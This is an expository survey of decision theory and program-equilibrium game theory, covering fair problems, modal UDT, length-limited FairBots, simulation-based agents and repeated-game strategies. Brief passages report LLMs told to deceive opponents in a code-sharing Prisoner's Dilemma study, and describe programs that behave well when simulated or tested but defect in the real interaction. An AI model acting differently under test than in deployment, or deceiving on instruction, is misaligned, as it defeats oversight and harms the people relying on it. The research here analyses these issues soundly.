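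## Can an agent be optimal on problems that judge only its actions?

So far, every opponent that has made an agent miss out responds to something other than the agent's action in that match, such as its text, its action in another match or what a theory can prove about it. One might therefore count only problems in which the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how it decides. This works fairly well for a single agent facing a fixed problem, because a procedure that searches the proofs of a strong enough theory does best on each such problem, but the approach doesn't carry over to games.

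### Fair problems

The idea comes from the debate about Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor puts $1,000 in box A, and puts $1 million in box B only if it predicts that the agent will take box B alone. The agent then takes either box B or both boxes. Agents who take both nearly always find box B empty, and some philosophers complain that the problem punishes rational behaviour.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) replies that the predictor responds only to the choice, however the agent arrived at it. The paper informally calls a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. It concedes that no decision theory does best on every problem, since a mind reader could pay agents for using a rival theory. The hope is that one theory does at least as well as every rival on all fair problems, if someone can define fairness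 precisely.

The wiki page *fair problem class* gives the example of paying an agent $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y, which is fair. Paying the $10 only if the agent chose X because it comes first in the alphabet is unfair, since an agent that chose X for the money gets nothing.

By this standard, an opponent that punishes agents for the exact text of their program is unfair. So is TrollBot, because it responds to what the agent does in another match. An opponent that runs the agent's program and copies its action is fair, since any agent gets 2 for cooperating with it and 1 for defecting. FairBot is harder to classify because it responds to the agent's action against it, but only if PA can prove what that action is.

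### Every decision theory fails some fair problem

drnickbone, a contributor to LessWrong, showed that restricting the problems in this way still leaves no best decision theory. Let T be any decision theory, meaning any general method for choosing an action. A predictor offers ten boxes, of which the agent may take one. Beforehand, the predictor simulated an agent that uses T on this same problem, and put $1 million in the box that this agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tied, it chose the one with the lowest number.

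An agent that uses T has at most a 10% chance of getting the money, because the money is in whichever of the ten boxes T is least likely to choose. Randomising doesn't help, because the predictor takes T's probabilities into account. Any other agent can work out where the money is and take it. The problem is fair, since the money is in the same box whoever is choosing.

*Functional Decision Theory*, which came out later, discusses a similar obstacle in a footnote. Its example is a problem that punishes anyone who takes the same action as a copy of Fiona, an agent that follows the theory the paper defends. The paper treats this as unfair to Fiona and proposes comparing her result with a rival's on the corresponding problem built around that rival, so that each agent would lose on its own version. But the paper has no way to construct that problem for an arbitrary rival.

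### Fair problems in provability logic

Benja Fallenstein turned drnickbone's argument into a theorem. The definitions allow any finite number of actions and outcomes, but two actions (a and b) and two outcomes (good and bad) are enough to illustrate them.

A *decision problem* is a set of formulas, one for each outcome, with a blank for the agent's action. A problem P is **provably extensional** if GL, the provability logic introduced earlier, proves that agents who take the same action get the same outcome:

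(A = B) → (P(A) = P(B)).

In terms of worlds, the outcome at each world depends only on the agent's action at that same world.

A *modal decision theory* is a set of formulas, one for each action, each with a blank for the outcome. Every mention of the outcome must be inside a □, so we can again work upwards from world 0, at each world finding the action before the outcome.

The most important example is **modal updateless decision theory**, or modal UDT, which Slepnev formulated. Updateless decision theory itself goes back to Wei Dai, who proposed in 2009 that an agent should choose a policy in advance for all the observations it might make. In the problems here the agent observes nothing, so choosing a policy is just choosing an action. The procedure is as follows:

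1. List the outcomes from best to worst, and list the actions in some fixed order.
2. Start with the best outcome. For each action in turn, check whether PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome".
3. Take the first action for which there is such a proof.
4. If no action has one, go on to the next-best outcome and repeat. If the list of outcomes runs out, take the first action.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe the same procedure as an algorithm. It needs a halting oracle, which they accept because the procedure is meant to define the best choice, not to be run.

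Step 2 has a more worrying problem. "If I take a, I get the good outcome" is true whenever the agent doesn't take a, whatever a would have led to. Soares and Fallenstein show that this can mislead the procedure when it evaluates another agent. Suppose an agent can pick High, Medium or Low, and always picks Low. PA proves that the agent doesn't pick Medium, so PA also proves that if the agent picks Medium, it gets the best outcome. The procedure may then recommend Medium, although High is better.

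When the procedure chooses for itself, it can't be misled in this way. If it took a because PA had proved that it wouldn't take a, PA would have proved something false.

### Working through an evil problem

The *evil problem* for a decision theory T computes which action T takes on that same problem. It then gives an agent the bad outcome if the agent takes that action, and the good outcome otherwise.

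Fallenstein constructs the problem with a self-referring formula, but we can find T's action without one. T always does the same as T, so T provably gets the bad outcome. T therefore acts exactly as it would if the outcome were bad whatever it did. For modal UDT with the actions listed in the order a, b, this gives:

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Modal UDT's action** | a | b | a |
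| **Modal UDT's outcome** | bad | bad | bad |
| **Action that gets the good outcome** | b | a | b |

At world 0 every □ statement is true, so modal UDT accepts the first statement it checks, "if I take a, I get the good outcome", and takes a. At world 1 modal UDT rejects that statement, which was false at world 0. The same statement about b was true at world 0, because modal UDT didn't take b there, so it takes b at world 1. At world 2 modal UDT rejects both statements, since each was false at a lower world, and checks the statements about the bad outcome. "If I take a, I get the bad outcome" is true at every lower world, so modal UDT takes a.

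Modal UDT's true action is therefore a, and it gets the bad outcome, whereas an agent that always takes b gets the good one. The problem is provably extensional because the last row of the table is the same for every agent.

The same argument applies to any modal decision theory T. Whatever T does on its own evil problem, an agent that always takes some other action does better. So no modal decision theory is optimal on all provably extensional problems.

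Modal UDT fails here because PA is too weak. Taking b does lead to the good outcome, but PA can't prove it. If PA could, modal UDT would act on a proof that some action leads to the good outcome and then get the bad one, so PA would have proved something false.

It is debatable whether modal UDT makes a mistake. If it had taken b, the evil problem would have rewarded a. Fallenstein points out that modal UDT looks bad only if we imagine replacing it with a different agent, not if we imagine it acting differently. One could also object that the winning agent takes the right action by chance, not because it is wiser, and that modal UDT could do just as well if told what that agent does. Fallenstein's positive results make this objection precise.

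### A strong enough theory for each problem

Fallenstein proves that for every provably extensional problem, there is a true axiom φ such that modal UDT, when it searches for proofs in PA plus φ, gets the best outcome any agent can get.

1. In such a problem each action has one true outcome, which is the same for every agent that takes it. Let φ state the outcome of each action.
2. Let x be an action that leads to the best available outcome. PA plus φ proves "if I take x, I get this outcome". The axiom gives the outcome for an agent that always takes x, and because the problem is provably extensional, anyone else who takes x gets the same.
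3. Modal UDT's search therefore stops at this statement or at an earlier one. The earlier statements are all about outcomes that are at least as good.
4. PA plus φ is sound, so the statement at which the search stops is true, and modal UDT gets the outcome that it describes.

This may not seem like much, since φ amounts to a list of the answers. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* replaces φ with something more natural, following a commenter's suggestion. It shows that modal UDT does at least as well as any rival modal decision theory on a provably extensional problem, if modal UDT's theory can prove which action the rival takes and what outcome it gets. The proof is nearly the same. Modal UDT can prove that if it takes the rival's action, it gets the rival's outcome, so its search stops at an outcome at least as good.

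Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then noticed that PA doesn't need a special axiom for each problem, only a strong enough statement of consistency. If n is large enough, PA+n settles any given statement built only from □, ⊥ and the logical connectives, just as it settles a modal agent's action. (The discussion of the post credits this fact to a book by the logician George Boolos.) The statements in φ are of this kind, so for each provably extensional problem there is some n such that modal UDT is optimal if it searches PA+n or any later theory in the series.

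According to the same discussion, the result should also hold for a version of UDT that "plays chicken". If this version finds a proof that it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action, so no sound theory can contain such a proof.

The table shows the effect of a stronger theory on the evil problem. From world 2 on, the problem always rewards b, so PA+2 is strong enough. Modal UDT with PA+2 has nothing to check at worlds 0 to 2, so it takes a there. At world 3 it switches to b because a led to the bad outcome at world 2, and it gets the good outcome from world 3 on.

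This doesn't contradict the theorem about evil problems, because modal UDT with PA+2 is a different decision theory from modal UDT with PA and has its own evil problem. On that problem, it takes action a at worlds 0 to 2, action b at world 3, and action a from world 4 on. It gets the bad outcome, while modal UDT with PA+4 gets the good one. In general, modal UDT with PA+(n+2) succeeds on the evil problem for modal UDT with PA+n. As with the WaitFairBots, each problem has a theory that is strong enough for it, but no theory is strong enough for all of them.

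### Running an agent and predicting it

The positive results require the outcome to depend on the agent's action at the same world. LaVictoire says such a problem *runs* the agent, because its formulas mention the action outside any □. A problem that *predicts* the agent mentions the action inside a □, so the outcome depends on what PA can prove about the action.

Fallenstein gives an example of a problem that does both. Taking b leads to a middling outcome. Taking a leads to the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take a, in which case it leads to the worst. PA is sound, so it never proves this about an agent that takes a. Every agent that takes a therefore gets the best outcome.

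Yet modal UDT takes b. It takes a only at world 0, where PA proves everything, including that the agent won't take a, so its only evidence about a is that a leads to the worst outcome. If modal UDT uses PA+1 instead, it ignores world 0, takes a and gets the best outcome, so a stronger theory still solves this particular problem.

No stronger theory solves a pair of problems that LaVictoire worked out with Herreshoff:

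- **The a-problem:** the outcome is good if PA proves that the agent takes a, and bad otherwise.
- **The b-problem:** the outcome is good if PA proves that the agent takes b, and bad otherwise.

An agent that always takes a succeeds at the a-problem, and an agent that always takes b succeeds at the b-problem, but no modal decision theory succeeds at both. Let T be a modal decision theory, and let A be its action on the a-problem and B its action on the b-problem.

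1. PA proves □⊥ → (A = B), because if PA is inconsistent, every □ statement is true and T takes the same action on every problem.
2. Suppose T gets the good outcome in both problems. Then PA proves that A is a and that B is b, so PA proves that A and B are different.
3. It follows from lines 1 and 2 that PA proves ¬□⊥, its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent. It isn't, so T gets the bad outcome in at least one of the two problems.

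The proof covers every modal decision theory, including modal UDT with PA+n for any n. If a is cooperation and b is defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, these are the same requirements that FairBot and UnfairBot impose on an agent.

Modal UDT with PA succeeds at the a-problem, where it takes a at every world. On the b-problem it takes a at worlds 0 and 1 and b from world 2 on. So it takes b, but PA can't prove this, and it gets the bad outcome. An agent that always takes b takes the same action but gets the good outcome, so the b-problem isn't extensional.

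Whether the b-problem is *intuitively* fair is less clear. It resembles Newcomb's problem with PA as the predictor. *Functional Decision Theory* defends Newcomb's predictor on the grounds that it doesn't care how or why agents take one box, "so long as you one-box predictably". But an agent's predictability depends on how it decides as well as what it does. This makes no difference if the predictor is always right about everyone. It can matter when the predictor is PA, which is never wrong about an agent but sometimes makes no prediction.

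### What this means for games

A fixed decision problem can run the agent instead of predicting it. Two players can't both run each other, because if each cooperated exactly when the other did, nothing would determine whether they both cooperate or both defect. At least one player has to predict the other, and modal agents all predict their opponents.

Fallenstein's results therefore apply to very few matches between modal agents. If a modal opponent looks only at how the agent acts against it, the opponent's action at a world can depend on the agent's actions at lower worlds, but not on the agent's action at the same world. The match is provably extensional only if the opponent's action doesn't depend on the agent at all, and the best reply to such an opponent is to defect. For opponents that look only at how the agent acts against them, the results guarantee only that modal UDT defects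 against those that ignore it, which DefectBot also does.

FairBot doesn't ignore the agent, and modal UDT does badly against it. The table shows the match when modal UDT uses PA and lists C before D:

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Modal UDT's action** | C | D | D | C | C |
| **FairBot's action** | C | C | D | D | D |
| **Modal UDT's payoff** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

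By world 4, cooperating has led to payoffs of 2 and 0 at different worlds, and defecting has led to payoffs of 3 and 1. PA therefore can't prove which payoff either action leads to. Modal UDT falls back on the first action in its list, which is to cooperate. FairBot has no proof that modal UDT cooperates, so it defects, and modal UDT gets 0.

Listing D first doesn't help. Modal UDT can then prove only one statement about its payoff, "if I cooperate, I get 0", and it cooperates because of that proof. The procedure doesn't account for the possibility that an action with no such proof, here defecting, might be better.

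So modal UDT is exploitable, even though for any given provably extensional problem, a strong enough theory makes it optimal. Listing C first but making D the action of last resort avoids the exploitation, as does listing D first and using PA+1. Modal UDT then gets 1 from FairBot, which is still less than the 2 that CooperateBot gets.

An agent can also do badly in a game by replying optimally to a fixed action. Soares and Fallenstein describe Slepnev's example, in which a person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person has heard that UDT is good at predicting people, and writes 9. The UDT agent predicts this and writes 1.

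Given the 9, the agent can do no better than write 1, and any other agent in its place would also get at most $1. But the person wrote 9 only because they expected the agent to write 1. Against an agent known to always write 5, writing 9 would have earned them nothing.

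## What becomes of unexploitability when computation is limited?

FairBot and the other modal agents search through infinitely many proofs, so no computer could run them. The obvious fix is to limit the length of the proofs they search. FairBot_k cooperates if there is a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It halts on every input because there are only finitely many proofs of that length to check.

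The limit doesn't make FairBot exploitable, because a sound theory never proves that a defector cooperates. But the limit can prevent cooperation. If k is 10, no proof fits within the limit, so two copies of FairBot_k defect against each other and get 1 each.

### Do two length-limited FairBots cooperate?

Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists this question for large k. At first, all of them gave either the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one. The tempting but wrong answer is that both programs defect, because each waits for the other until both searches run out.

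Löb's theorem doesn't settle the matter, because it guarantees only that a proof exists, and the proof might be longer than k. Raising k until the proof fits doesn't obviously help either, since changing k changes the programs and therefore the statement to prove.

Critch therefore proved a version of the theorem that covers all values of k at once. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose PA proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, there is a threshold such that PA proves p(k) for every k above it.

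For the FairBots, p(k) is the statement that FairBot_k cooperates with its copy, and f(k) is k. The theorem's assumption holds by FairBot_k's definition, so two copies cooperate whenever k is above the threshold. The theorem doesn't specify how high the threshold is.

How fast f must grow depends on two costs:

- **Writing k down.** Critch uses a version of PA that writes numbers in binary and allows abbreviations. A proof about all k becomes a proof about one particular k by adding a line that contains k, which takes about log₂ k characters. A million has only 20 binary digits.
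- **Proving that a proof exists.** A proof that φ has a proof of k characters may itself need more than k characters. Critch expects the length to grow only in proportion to k in proof systems designed for easy checking.

If he is right about the second cost, f only has to grow faster than log k, and f(k) = k easily does. The proof of the theorem shows where the costs come in:

1. Choose a limit g(k) that grows faster than log k but is small enough to leave room within f(k). The diagonal lemma supplies a statement ψ(k) that is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".
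2. Suppose ψ(k) has such a proof. PA can then prove that it has one, and combining the two proofs gives a proof of p(k). For large k the combined proof fits within f(k) characters, so p(k) is true by assumption.
3. Step 2 has just established ψ(k) for all large k, in a single proof of fixed length.
4. Putting a particular k into that proof adds only about log₂ k characters. For large k, ψ(k) therefore has a proof of at most g(k) characters.
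5. By step 2, p(k) is true.

### Cooperation between different programs

Critch's second theorem covers programs with different texts and different limits. It applies to any two *fair* agents. An agent is fair if PA proves that it cooperates whenever there is a proof, at most k + G(L) characters long, that its opponent cooperates, where L is the length of the opponent's code. The extra G(L) characters are there because the opponent's code contains the opponent's own limit, and a proof about the opponent has to include that number.

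If proofs about proofs grow only in proportion to the original proofs, G(L) = 7L² is enough, or 7 million extra characters for an opponent with 1,000 characters of code. For any two fair agents, there is then a threshold such that they cooperate whenever both their limits exceed it.

A fair agent can still be exploited. CooperateBot, for example, is fair because it cooperates whether or not there is a proof that its opponent will cooperate. FairBot_k is unexploitable because it cooperates *only* if there is such a proof. The journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019), presents the theorem as a result about agents whose criteria for cooperating are unexploitable.

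### Which results carry over?

Some arguments about unlimited agents no longer work when proofs have a length limit. PA can't prove that the unlimited FairBot defects against DefectBot, but it can prove that FairBot_k does, because FairBot_k halts. However, a proof that goes through FairBot_k's whole search, checking every text of up to k characters, is far longer than k, so another agent with the same limit won't find it.

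Limiting computation affects the match between FairBot and CUPOD, the agent that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. The unlimited FairBot exploits CUPOD, but the argument for this relies on the fact that PA can't prove that a proof doesn't exist. Critch, Dennis and Russell listed the match with limited proof lengths as an open problem.

Duclaux and colleagues solved it with a symmetry argument. In their proof system, swapping the symbols for C and D throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns FairBot_k into CUPOD_k. It also turns "CUPOD_k cooperates with FairBot_k", which FairBot_k tries to prove, into "FairBot_k defects against CUPOD_k", which CUPOD_k tries to prove. So either both proof searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot_k would cooperate while CUPOD_k defected, which is impossible because FairBot_k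 is unexploitable. Both therefore fail, so FairBot_k defects, CUPOD_k cooperates, and FairBot_k gets 3. This holds for every k, however small.

PrudentBot is harder to analyze than FairBot when computation is limited. Barasz and colleagues updated their paper in 2021 to say that bounded analogues of its results had yet to be proved. In 2022, Oesterheld noted that the details of the proof search matter more for PrudentBot than for FairBot and leave some problems open.

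### Simulation with a small chance of cooperating outright

Searching for proofs takes a lot of computation even when their length is limited. If the proof language had only two characters, there would be more than 10³⁰ texts of 100 characters to check. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* adds that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what an opponent will do if it is something like a large neural network. An agent can still run the opponent's program without understanding it.

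The ε-grounded FairBot, a program from *Robust program equilibrium*, cooperates with probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result.

If ε = 0.05 and the program meets its copy, each simulation starts another with probability 0.95. Eventually a simulated program cooperates outright, and each program above it in the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate with certainty and get 2. The average number of nested simulations is 0.95/0.05 = 19, or 20 runs including the original program's. The chain reaches 100 simulations about 0.6% of the time.

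Against DefectBot, the program cooperates 5% of the time. It gets 0 in those cases and 1 in the rest, for an average of 0.95. It is therefore exploitable by the strict definition, but it loses only 0.05 on average.

In fact, no opponent can push its average below 0.95. Suppose the opponent cooperates with it with probability q, and that the simulation uses fresh random numbers. The program then cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95q, and the average payoffs are:

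- 0.95 + 1.05q for the ε-grounded FairBot
- 1.1 + 0.9q for the opponent

Both payoffs rise with q. An opponent that always defects gets 1.1, while one that always cooperates gets 2, so the opponent's author has no reason to exploit the program, even though they could. With the payoffs used here, two ε-grounded FairBots are in equilibrium as long as ε is at most 1/2.

One could call such a program approximately unexploitable, meaning that its average payoff against any opponent is at most ε below its security level. It also never averages more than 3ε, here 0.15, less than its opponent. But the probability that it cooperates while its opponent defects can be much higher than ε. If q is about 0.47, this happens in about 26% of matches. The program still averages about 1.45, because the opponent also often cooperates while the program defects.

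A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the simulations longer:

| ε | Average number of simulations against a copy | Its average payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.99 | 1.02 |

Setting ε to 0 would remove the loss, but two copies would then simulate each other forever. Having the program defect outright with probability ε would also be safe, but every chain of simulations between copies would end in defection, so both copies would defect.

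The bound on the loss assumes that the opponent's program can't tell a simulation from the real match. A program that could tell them apart could cooperate when simulated and defect in the real match, leaving the ε-grounded FairBot with 0 every time. Duclaux and colleagues likewise point out that testing a program on sample inputs deters bad behaviour only if the program can't distinguish the tests from the real interaction.

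Slow opponents are another problem, since the program has to wait for its opponent's program to finish. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists potentially long run times among the program's weaknesses.

### Can provers and simulators cooperate with each other?

If two players each pick a sensible program, one based on proofs and the other on simulation, the programs generally cooperate, as Oesterheld showed in 2022.

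Let B be the statement that the ε-grounded FairBot is certain to cooperate with FairBot. If PA proves B, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, B is true, because the ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's cooperation. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves □B → B, and by Löb's theorem it proves B. Both programs therefore cooperate. Oesterheld's explanation is that playing against the ε-grounded FairBot is like playing against a copy of oneself.

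His proof ignores limits on proof length. But PA proves the corresponding implication for every FairBot_k, so Critch's theorem gives the same result for large enough k. The simulator still doesn't avoid the computation that proof search requires in this match, because it has to run FairBot_k's entire search.

Proofs in PA also have to deal with a program that uses random numbers. Oesterheld treats these numbers as an extra input, a string of random bits. If ε is 1/16, for example, the program cooperates outright when the first four bits are all 0, and a proof only has to cover two cases, strings that start with four 0s and strings that don't.

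PrudentBot cooperates only with opponents that provably defect against DefectBot, but the ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore changes PrudentBot to require only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. If ε is 0.05 and θ is 0.99, PrudentBot defects and averages 1.1 while the ε-grounded FairBot averages 0.95, although both would get 2 by cooperating. Lowering θ doesn't make PrudentBot exploitable, because it still applies the same test of whether the opponent cooperates with it.

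A fourth program, CIMCIC, cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate if CIMCIC does. If PA is sound, the opponent will then cooperate, so CIMCIC is also unexploitable. For suitable ε and θ, any two of these four programs cooperate with each other and are in equilibrium.

### More players and other games

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that the ε-grounded FairBot may never halt when there are three players. With ε = 0.05, each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.95, so each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average. The chance that the program ever halts is then only about 5%.

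The paper's solution requires a sequence of random numbers that all the programs can read. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and treats the count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. If the count is zero, it acts without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, on the same sequence with some numbers removed from the start. The simulated programs have lower counts, so the simulations must end. The average run time is still infinite for small ε because the programs repeat the same simulations, but storing the results makes it finite.

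With shared random numbers, these programs can achieve in equilibrium any average payoffs that the players could reach together, provided each player gets more than their minimax payoff. Without shared random numbers, they can't achieve some of these equilibria, because a simulation shows only one sample of what the opponent might do. If an opponent defects with probability q, a single simulation detects this with probability at most q.

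The paper illustrates the problem with a game of trust. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If player 1 sends it, the money doubles to $6, and player 2 either returns $4 or keeps everything. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's program once and sends the money if the simulated program returns the $4. If player 2's program keeps everything a quarter of the time, player 1 sends the money three quarters of the time, and player 2 averages $2.25, compared with $2 if it always returned the $4.

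Player 1 can fix this by running two independent simulations and sending the money only if player 2's program returns it in both. The same greedy program then averages about $1.69, and player 2 can't profit from any amount of greed. This works if player 2's program returns the money without simulating anyone, because the simulations then always end.

Checking more samples isn't always enough. In another example, three pirates can share 30 gold pieces equally. A pirate who defects can take 14 unless the other two both hire a lawyer. But if that pirate defects at random, the other two may not both find out, since their simulations are independent. The paper proves that without shared random numbers, no programs that only simulate each other can sustain the equal split in equilibrium.

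The Prisoner's Dilemma used here doesn't have this problem. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. The paper shows that in games where each player's action contributes separately to the payoffs, as here, simulation can support every outcome that gives each player more than their minimax payoff, provided the players can reach it by randomising independently.

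### What happens when people and language models write the programs?

According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing opponents' code proved so fragile in a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. A later tournament instead gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had large language models write the programs. They first tested whether models could predict a program's behaviour by reading it. For each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the models had to say whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names and comments removed. An agent that relied on such predictions could be exploited whenever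 it mistook a defector for a cooperator, whereas FairBot_k merely defects when it fails to find a proof.

In the main experiment, two copies of the model Kimi K2 each wrote a Python program to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program received the other's code. The researchers ran the experiment ten times, with ten matches in each run. After each match, both models saw the opponent's program and could rewrite their own. The researchers told some models just to maximise their payoffs, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to use deception where it helped.

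The models told not to deceive got lower payoffs against the other two types than against their own type, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the exploitation as moderate. The deceptive models didn't do substantially better than their opponents. These results are average payoffs against three types of opponent, all written by the same model, so they don't show how badly a program could do against an opponent designed to exploit it.

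The programs used their opponents' code most in the first match, and much less afterwards. They also became simpler, as the models settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move, so it doesn't need to read any code.

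## What can an agent guarantee against strangers in a repeated game?

In a repeated game, the same two players choose between C and D in every round. After each round, each player sees the other's move but not the other's code. A strategy is a rule that picks the next move, possibly at random, based on the moves so far. Unless a number of rounds is given, the game goes on forever and payoffs are long-run averages per round.

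By the strict definition, the only unexploitable strategy in such a game is always-defect, which defects in every round. If a strategy ever cooperates after some sequence of moves, an opponent can play its part in that sequence and then defect. Because both players move at the same time, the strategy can't respond to the defection until the next round. Any strategy that cooperates therefore risks losing some rounds, so it is more useful to ask how much it can lose in total.

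### Tit-for-tat is never more than one round behind

In any round, the opponent earns 3 more than tit-for-tat by defecting while tit-for-tat cooperates, 3 less by cooperating while tit-for-tat defects, and the same amount otherwise. After the opponent takes a 3-point lead, tit-for-tat defects until the opponent cooperates again, and that cooperation gives the 3 points back.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
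|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent** | C | D | D | C | D |
| **Tit-for-tat** | C | C | D | D | C |
| **Opponent's total lead** | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

To prove this in general, let d_t be 1 if the opponent defects in round t and 0 if it cooperates, and let d_0 be 0, since tit-for-tat opens with cooperation. Tit-for-tat's move in round t is the opponent's move in round t − 1, so the opponent's lead changes by 3(d_t − d_{t−1}) in that round. Over T rounds, these changes add up to 3d_T because the other terms cancel. Tit-for-tat is therefore never ahead, since it is 3 points behind if the opponent defected in the last round and level otherwise.

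In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this limit on the difference between the two payoffs also gives a minimum for tit-for-tat's own payoff. The two players together earn at least 2 points in every round, so if they are level after T rounds, tit-for-tat has at least T points. If tit-for-tat is 3 points behind, then in at least one round only one player cooperated, and together they earned 3 points in that round. Their total is then at least 2T + 1, so tit-for-tat has at least T − 1. Its average per round is therefore at least 1 − 1/T, or 0.999 after 1,000 rounds, and in the long run it gets at least its security level of 1. Always-defect guarantees that too, but tit-for-tat can also get 2 per round from a cooperative opponent.

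*When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2013) identifies the other symmetric two-player games in which this works. It calls a strategy essentially unbeatable if no opponent can lead by more than the largest lead possible in a single round, and proves that tit-for-tat is essentially unbeatable exactly when the game is an exact potential game. In these games, each action x can be given a number f(x) such that a player who chooses x against y earns f(x) − f(y) more than the opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, f(D) is 3 and f(C) is 0. The terms in the sum over rounds then cancel as before.

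Every symmetric game with two actions meets this condition, as do some larger ones, including a standard model of two competing firms. In rock-paper-scissors, which does not meet it, an opponent who always plays whatever beats its own previous move will beat tit-for-tat in every round after the first.

Outside the Prisoner's Dilemma, a strategy can keep level with its opponent and still do badly. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. Tit-for-tat is essentially unbeatable in this game, but against a driver who always goes straight, it goes straight from the second round on and averages 0, although always swerving would guarantee 1. No strategy for Chicken can both keep level on average and guarantee the security level of 1, because against this driver swerving earns 1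 to the opponent's 4, and going straight earns 0. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting achieves both.

### Copying only what works

Duersch and colleagues also studied a more selective rule, imitate-if-better, which copies the opponent's last move only if the opponent earned more in that round. According to *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010), the idea came from an experiment in which people played a market game against computers using various learning rules. On average, people easily beat every rule except this one.

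In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an imitator of this kind that starts by cooperating is the same as **grim trigger**, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever. A defector never earns less than its opponent, so the imitator never has a reason to switch back.

Duersch and colleagues prove that an opponent can build an unlimited lead over this imitator exactly when the game contains a set of actions like rock, paper and scissors, in which each action loses to another in the set. If the imitator starts in such a set, the opponent can always play the action that beats the imitator's current one. After each loss, the imitator switches to the action that beat it. Without such a set, it can never return to an action it has left, so it loses at most k − 1 rounds in a game with k actions.

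Some games are therefore safe for imitate-if-better but not for tit-for-tat. Duersch and colleagues give an example with three actions, A, B and C. An opponent who cycles through them gains 8 points on tit-for-tat every three rounds. Imitate-if-better would stop at C, which no action beats.

For games with more than two players, Ueda (2023), in *Unexploitable Games and Unbeatable Strategies*, gives a sufficient condition for imitate-if-better to average at least as much as every other player. Every set of actions must contain one whose user never earns less than anyone else while all players keep to that set. Ueda calls such games unexploitable, applying the term to the game rather than to an agent. Ueda proves a converse only for games in which players who act differently always earn different amounts.

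The simplest example is the public goods game. Each player can contribute to a pool, which is multiplied and shared equally among everyone. The multiplier is too small for a contributor to get their own contribution back, so each player does better by not contributing. A strategy that contributes exactly when all the others contributed in the previous round is unbeaten. With two players, this is tit-for-tat.

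### Partners, rivals and friendly rivals

*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) describes two kinds of strategy. A *rival* never gets a lower average payoff than its opponent. A *partner* achieves mutual cooperation with a copy of itself, and if an opponent's defections push the partner's average payoff below 2, the opponent's also falls below 2. Always-defect is only a rival, while generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes cooperates after the opponent has defected, is only a partner.

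Murase and Baek use the term *friendly rival* for a strategy that cooperates with a copy of itself and never averages less than its opponent. If both players use a friendly rival, neither gains by switching. A player who switches averages no more than the other player, and their averages sum to at most 4, so the player who switched gets at most 2, which is what mutual cooperation already gave.

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are friendly rivals as long as nobody mistakenly makes the opposite move to the one they intended. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns defecting and average 1.5 until the next mistake. Two grim trigger players do even worse, because both keep defecting after one mistake. A friendly rival has to forgive accidental defections to be a partner and punish deliberate ones to be a rival, even though the two look the same.

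Friendly rivals that can cope with rare mistakes do exist, but they need to remember more than one round. Murase and Baek searched through all the deterministic strategies that look at a fixed number of past rounds. With one round, none of the 16 strategies qualifies. With two rounds, 8 of 65,536 do, and with three rounds, about 7 trillion do, or roughly one in 2.6 million. They picked out one that is easy to describe and named it CAPRI after its five rules:

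- **Cooperate** if both players cooperated in the last three rounds.
- **Accept** punishment, by cooperating, after defecting by mistake.
- **Punish** the other player's defection from mutual cooperation by defecting once.
- **Recover** cooperation if either player cooperates during mutual defection.
- **In** all other cases, defect.

Suppose Alice and Bob both play CAPRI and Bob defects by mistake. In the next round Alice defects and Bob cooperates, and after that both cooperate again. Each has earned 3 once and 0 once, so neither is ahead.

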